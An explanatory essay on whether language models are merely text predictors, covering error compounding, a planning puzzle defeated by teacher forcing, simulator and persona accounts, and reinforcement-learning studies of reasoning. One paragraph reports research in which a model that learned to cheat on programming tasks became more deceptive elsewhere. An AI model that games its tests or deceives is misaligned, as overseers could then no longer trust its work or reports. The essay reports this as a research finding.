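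*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) examines whether models follow the grammar of a complicated sentence or rely on what is plausible. On hard questions about very complex sentences, Claude without extended reasoning was right 18.0% of the time when the sentence was plausible and 15.6% when it was implausible. With reasoning, it was right 58.8% and 60.8% of the time. On easy questions about equally complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 48.9 percentage points for implausible sentences and 13.7 for plausible ones, so Claude relied less on plausibility. But reasoning helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on the plausible sentences, so it doesn't reliably remove the influence of plausibility.

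### Do small errors add up?

Another argument aims to show that text predictors can't produce long, correct answers at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, attribute it to several researchers, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. If each token that a model writes has a probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that all *n* tokens are right is

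(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 200 tokens only 13% of the time. With a lower error rate, the same problem appears in longer answers. At one error in 10,000 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens is almost always right, but one of 10,000 tokens is right only 37% of the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on assumptions that often fail, such as there being only one correct sequence of tokens. That is roughly true when copying a serial number, but there are many good ways to word an explanation, and an unexpected word doesn't make the explanation wrong.

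The formula also gives every token in every answer the same chance of being wrong, but errors may be concentrated in a few difficult answers. Suppose nine answers in ten contain no errors, and the model gets 10% of the tokens wrong in the tenth. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of the answers are completely right.

The most important assumption is that mistakes are never corrected. A model can correct an error in what it has written, or a separate program can check each step and have the model try again. Suppose a 100-token answer has ten steps of ten tokens each. At an error rate of 1% per token, each step is right about 90% of the time. If the checking program catches every error and allows up to three attempts at each step, the whole answer is right about 99% of the time.

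Such a checker is easier to imagine for arithmetic than for history, and further attempts help little if the model keeps making the same mistake. The formula is therefore a fair warning about long tasks where errors are hard to detect. But it isn't specific to text prediction, because it would also apply to a person who did a long calculation without going back to correct mistakes.

The opposing argument is equally general. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any sequence equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A next-token predictor could therefore, in principle, produce any distribution of texts, including an expert's carefully planned work. But Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that both arguments leave open whether training would produce such a predictor.

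### A route that training hides

During training on existing text, a model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Engineers call this teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it can prevent a model from learning to plan, and they devised a simple puzzle to test their claim.

The puzzle is a map in which several separate paths lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start (the center) and the goal (the end of one arm), and has to write out the route between them. Suppose one arm runs 7, 12, 40, 22 and the other runs 7, 31, 66, 5. If the goal is 5, the answer is "7, 31, 66, 5". The hard part is choosing 31 instead of 12. A simple way to do this is to work back from the goal, since only one connection leads to 5, only one leads to 66, and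 so on.

With teacher forcing, the model can learn to predict most of the answer without learning this method. When it predicts 66, 31 is already in the training text it has been given, so it only needs to find the connection that starts at 31. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its trainer.

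Once a model has learned the cheat, it can learn to plan only from the first choice after the start. That choice is right only if every step of the backward search is right, so training doesn't reward the model for learning part of the method. With ten possible operations for each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would work. Under some simplifying assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

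They trained several networks on 200,000 such maps until the networks made no errors on them. The networks included Mamba, which has a different architecture from transformers, and several transformers, one of them a large GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text. On new maps of exactly the same shape, all the networks did no better than choosing an arm at random, which gives 50% accuracy with two arms and 20% with five. When the researchers put a network on a randomly chosen arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

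Two changes to the training support their explanation. When the networks had to write the route backwards from the goal, where every step is a simple lookup, even networks with no earlier training learned the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the earlier part of the answer with dummy tokens, so that a network had to work out the entire route from the map. Most networks then failed to learn even the training examples, but some learned to solve new maps of the easier kinds.

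Unlike the bare dismissal, this argument is about a particular ability and how training on prediction can fail to produce it, but its scope is narrow. The networks that wrote the route backwards also predicted one token at a time, so the failure came from the order of the answer combined with teacher forcing. The networks also couldn't write out a search before choosing the first step. Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares its rhymes in advance, so next-token prediction doesn't prevent all planning.

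Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that story writing has the same problem. An author may invent the backstory that resolves a conflict before writing the conflict, but the reader sees the conflict first. A model might learn to write resolutions that fit the preceding pages without learning to plan them, and so produce arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings. They say this conjecture is difficult to test.

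### Which character is it writing?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have used the predictor description to ask what a chatbot's words reveal about its aims. "Simulators", an influential 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compared a model like GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops but have no goals. Such a model can continue a text about an honest doctor, a swindler or two people quarrelling. The characters may have goals, but it doesn't follow that the model shares them.

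In a 2023 paper with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, Shanahan similarly suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, which lets us describe the role in human terms without attributing the same qualities to the system. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and the user tries to guess it. A person would have chosen the object at the start, but a model may not have. If the user gives up and has the model generate its final answer several times, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies.

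How much we learn by calling a language model a simulator is debatable. One can imagine a character who would write almost any given text, so "the model is simulating someone" fits a helpful answer and a threat equally well. The idea can be tested only if one says beforehand which character to expect. The word "simulator" may also suggest too much, since even the best predictor can ignore whatever leaves no trace in the text.

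In 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a more specific account, the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a network to enact many characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Rewarding a behaviour should therefore make the network more likely to enact the kind of character who behaves that way, and to show that character's other habits.

Anthropic had already reported a result that fits this expectation. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive in unrelated situations, but much less so if it was told during training that cheating was acceptable. Readers would expect a character who cheats to behave differently later from one who takes a permitted shortcut, even if both write the same code. The result doesn't prove the account, since cheating and deception might be linked inside the network without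 forming anything like a character. The account also leaves open whether a network has tendencies of its own besides those of the assistant it enacts.

### Harder or impossible

A forecast based on the predictor description can easily turn into a claim about what a model can't do. "GPT-4 will decode a nonsense message less accurately than a sensible one" is a comparison that an experiment could have refuted. "GPT-4 can't decode a nonsense message, because it only predicts text" was already false in 2023, since GPT-4 decoded 13% of such messages. A year later, o1 decoded 47%.

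*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the reasoning behind *Embers of Autoregression* as computational-level analysis, which examines the problem a system has to solve. Because the same problem can have many solutions, this kind of analysis can suggest where a model might be weak but can't by itself establish that the model lacks an ability. That also requires an argument about what training can produce, such as Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about their puzzle. Someone who asks a model to copy an unusual clause from a contract therefore has good reason to check that it hasn't substituted the standard wording, but can't conclude from this analysis alone that it always will.

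## Does the description still fit models trained by reinforcement and given tools?

A base model learns from existing text, while a model in reinforcement learning learns from text it writes itself, with no correct next token to compare each token with. Many current assistants were trained in both ways, and many also run inside programs that carry out commands for them. Calling these systems predictors may therefore be less informative than calling a base model one.

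### Training on a score

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the form of reinforcement learning that developers use for mathematics and programming. The model receives a problem and writes a complete answer, including its working. A program gives the answer a reward of 1 if the result is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward.

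In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer receives a score relative to the others. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the formula:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these scores. Every token gets its answer's score, whether or not it contributed to the result, so a false start in a right answer becomes more probable too. But over many answers, the steps that usually lead to success gain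 the most.

The checking program can favour good reasoning even though it checks only the result. Suppose one attempt in five is soundly reasoned, and sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.26, so sound attempts usually score above the average and unsound ones below it. Wen and colleagues prove that this holds, given enough attempts, whenever sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to produce the right answer. They concede that training may also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to give right answers.

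A predictor that recognises author B, who always forgets to carry, predicts 33 after "17 + 26 =", but a model rewarded for correct sums learns to write 43, whoever wrote the page. The reward also doesn't require the model to match the variety of human writing, because it can get the full reward by answering in the same words every time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that when a base model answered the same competition problem 16 times, its answers began in 15.6 different ways on average. After reinforcement learning, the average was 3.2, and the model usually began "Alright, I have this problem".

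As with preference training, the model's token probabilities no longer estimate how existing text continues. The model could be described as predicting the text of successful answers, but the checking program, rather than existing writing, determines which answers are successful.

### Is later training only a layer?

Kelsey Piper's case in The Argument relies on this difference. She notes that GPT-2 continued her question with invented history, while assistants answer it. She claims that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see comes from work done after engineers have built a next-token predictor. She thinks calling the assistants "next-word predictors" is far less accurate than calling them machines for interpreting text and finding the response their creators will most approve of.

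"A machine for producing approved responses" describes the later training better, but putting "just" in front of it gives a sceptic no better reason to deny that the machine understands anything.

The reader who defended Harper replied that almost all the information in a language model is already in the base model, and that companies work hard to make the result feel like a conversation with a mind. On this view, later training only shifts the base model's predictions.

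Post-training changes the same weights as pretraining, so it is not a separate layer that one can simply take off. Lin illustrates the complication with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. Its censorship of political topics lies partly in the weights and partly in filters around the official app. Independent groups have removed much of the censorship in the weights through further training or editing, and report that the model's reasoning largely survived. The "layer" can therefore be partly removed, but only by changing the network again.

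Piper and her reader also disagree about where an assistant's abilities come from. Researchers have investigated this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning.

### New abilities or old ones?

Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. They reasoned that a model that had learned to solve new problems should solve more than its base model no matter how many attempts both get.

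An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Chance of solving problem 1 in one attempt | Chance of solving problem 2 in one attempt | Average success in one attempt | Average success within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better at a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

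Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

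The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' answers. On two problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model's loss on the trained model's answers was about as low as on its own more typical answers. Two problems are a very small sample, but the result fits the reader's claim that later training shifts an existing distribution.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers similar evidence from school mathematics. It selected 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

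Reinforcement learning raised a small model's single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and Zhang and colleagues examined which tokens accounted for the gain. They let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, around nine tenths of the full gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

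*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an even stronger effect, in which fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart. We would expect this of a text predictor, since some openings in its training text lead to careful working and others don't. But choosing a few tokens can take a lot of skill. Each replaced token changes everything the base model writes afterwards, and the trained model had to process the text at every step to supply the right ones. When Zhang and colleagues put the base model's own most probable token in the same places, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

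These results suggest that Piper gives later training too much credit, but they don't support dismissing models as merely predicting text. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a base model can already do, next-token prediction had already produced the ability to solve some competition problems. The later training still matters a great deal in practice, because someone without a checking program can't tell which of 128 answers is right.

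Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, expanded the range of problems a model could solve. In distillation, a model trains by next-token prediction on solutions written by a stronger model, so prediction training added abilities in this comparison. The stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been through reinforcement learning, which may have contributed to those solutions.

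Wen and colleagues objected that a model given many attempts is more likely to reach the right number by bad reasoning, so they counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva, possibly because its training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

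Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each answer and checked some of its verdicts by hand, but it can still make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had also checked reasoning by hand, on a few hard problems, and usually found at least one sound solution from the base model. They also saw base models overtake the reinforcement-trained ones in programming, where a lucky guess hardly ever passes every test. Luck probably explains part of the base models' success in mathematics, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern.

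### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning might fail to add abilities because of the scoring formula. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

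They got around this by giving models a few teacher-written solutions to problems at or just beyond the edge of their ability, and then applying reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts had risen by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain can't be due to reinforcement alone, because the models also learned from the teacher's solutions, which is again a form of prediction.

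In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model without a teacher. They based a new programming language on Manufactoria, an old computer game about factories that sort robots by coloured patterns, so that the training text could not contain solutions in that language. At first, a model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. When the model eventually produced a few complete solutions, they went back to rewarding only those. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model also solved new puzzles of the same kind.

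This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement can add an ability, although the model had already been through some post-training. Failing 128 times doesn't prove that the original model had no chance of success, as a supporter of the other view could point out. But the network gives almost any sequence of tokens some probability, so if a chance of one in a billion billion counted as an existing ability, no training could add a new one.

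The new ability might also be a combination of old ones. Yuan and colleagues taught models two operations, *f* and *g*, separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to calculate *f*(*g*(*x*)). Park, Kaur and Arora (*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to make a target, such as 13 from 2, 3 and 7. The trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and puzzles whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure, so they seemed to be reusing parts of earlier solutions.

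But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement didn't improve performance on chained problems unless earlier training had included some two-part examples, even though the model could do every part. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that skills strengthened separately didn't reliably combine, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy. Sun and colleagues likewise found that their models did worst on problems different in kind.

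Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement adds abilities depends on what the model can do beforehand. If a model sometimes finds complete solutions, reinforcement makes them more frequent. If it can do every part but rarely puts the parts together, reinforcement may teach it to combine them, provided it succeeds often enough to earn some reward. If it can't do one of the parts, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some that could do every part still didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on worked examples of combining the parts made reinforcement effective.

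*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this account. For tasks like those in pretraining, reinforcement improved single-attempt accuracy but not success within 128 attempts. It improved both when the training problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also found that the pattern varied with the task and model size. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, so it can't show how much reinforcement has added to the largest commercial assistants.

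### A predictor that acts

An assistant with tools works in a loop. The network writes a command, such as a database query, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the context window. The network then continues from the longer text. Lin argues that next-token prediction inside such a loop can carry out a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation. Every step is still a next-token prediction in form, but the tokens can now trigger actions. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't change the weather, a command that deletes a file changes what the model finds when it next lists the folder.

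Lin's example is GeneGPT, an early system that connected a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A better-controlled comparison tested GPT-4 on questions about current facts. Adding search results to the prompt improved its accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. The network and its training were the same with and without the search results, so the fact that it predicts text can't explain the difference.

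Tools can also take a system beyond what its training text contains. AlphaEvolve, which Lin cites, has a language model propose programs, scores them automatically, and bases further proposals on the best ones. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several. Lin attributes such discoveries to the search and the scoring as well as the model. The approach works best where a program can check the result, and less well where people disagree about what a good answer is.

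Having a policy doesn't show much, since a chess program has one too. Lin therefore distinguishes competence from agency and recommends using words such as "belief" and "intention" only for carefully specified functions. On this view, a system can choose useful actions over many steps without having a mind like ours.

### What success can refute

Some people who dismiss language models also forecast that a system will fail at some task because it only predicts text. Piper answers with examples from her own work in early 2026. She told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that she needed a base model that would run on her laptop, and within five minutes it had installed GPT-2. Claude was also modifying a video game for her at the time. When the game crashed, she mentioned that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. Claude found the image, read the message and changed the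 code, and the game then worked.

Anyone who said that a text predictor couldn't do this would have to admit either that some text predictors can or that Claude is more than a text predictor. Either way, they would be giving up their original argument. The examples are anecdotes, though, and don't show how often Claude fails. One commenter asked whether Piper would give Claude a credit card and let it book her flights.

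Lin reports a more systematic comparison with people, in which PaperQA2, a system that finds and summarises scientific papers, answered questions about the research literature with 85.2% precision. Experts with PhD-level training, who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions, reached 73.8%. The result is evidence against the idea that such systems can produce only plausible-sounding science. It is weaker evidence of what the network can do alone, because the system also searches for papers and reads them.

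Such results don't refute the milder forecast that unlikely text will be harder for a model, which held even for o1. They also don't show whether a system understands the tasks it succeeds at. A calculator multiplies large numbers more reliably than any person, but few people would say it understands multiplication. Piper grants that displaying an aspect of intelligence might not be the same as having it. She objects to arguing from token prediction when one's real reason is that machines aren't conscious.

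Piper also claims that, for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict what Claude will do is to imagine what a very smart and motivated person would do. If that were reliably true, interpretationists would count it as evidence that Claude has beliefs and goals. She offers no measurements to support the claim, and one of her readers called it hyperbolic. Even accurate predictions of this kind wouldn't persuade someone who thinks understanding requires a body or conscious experience.
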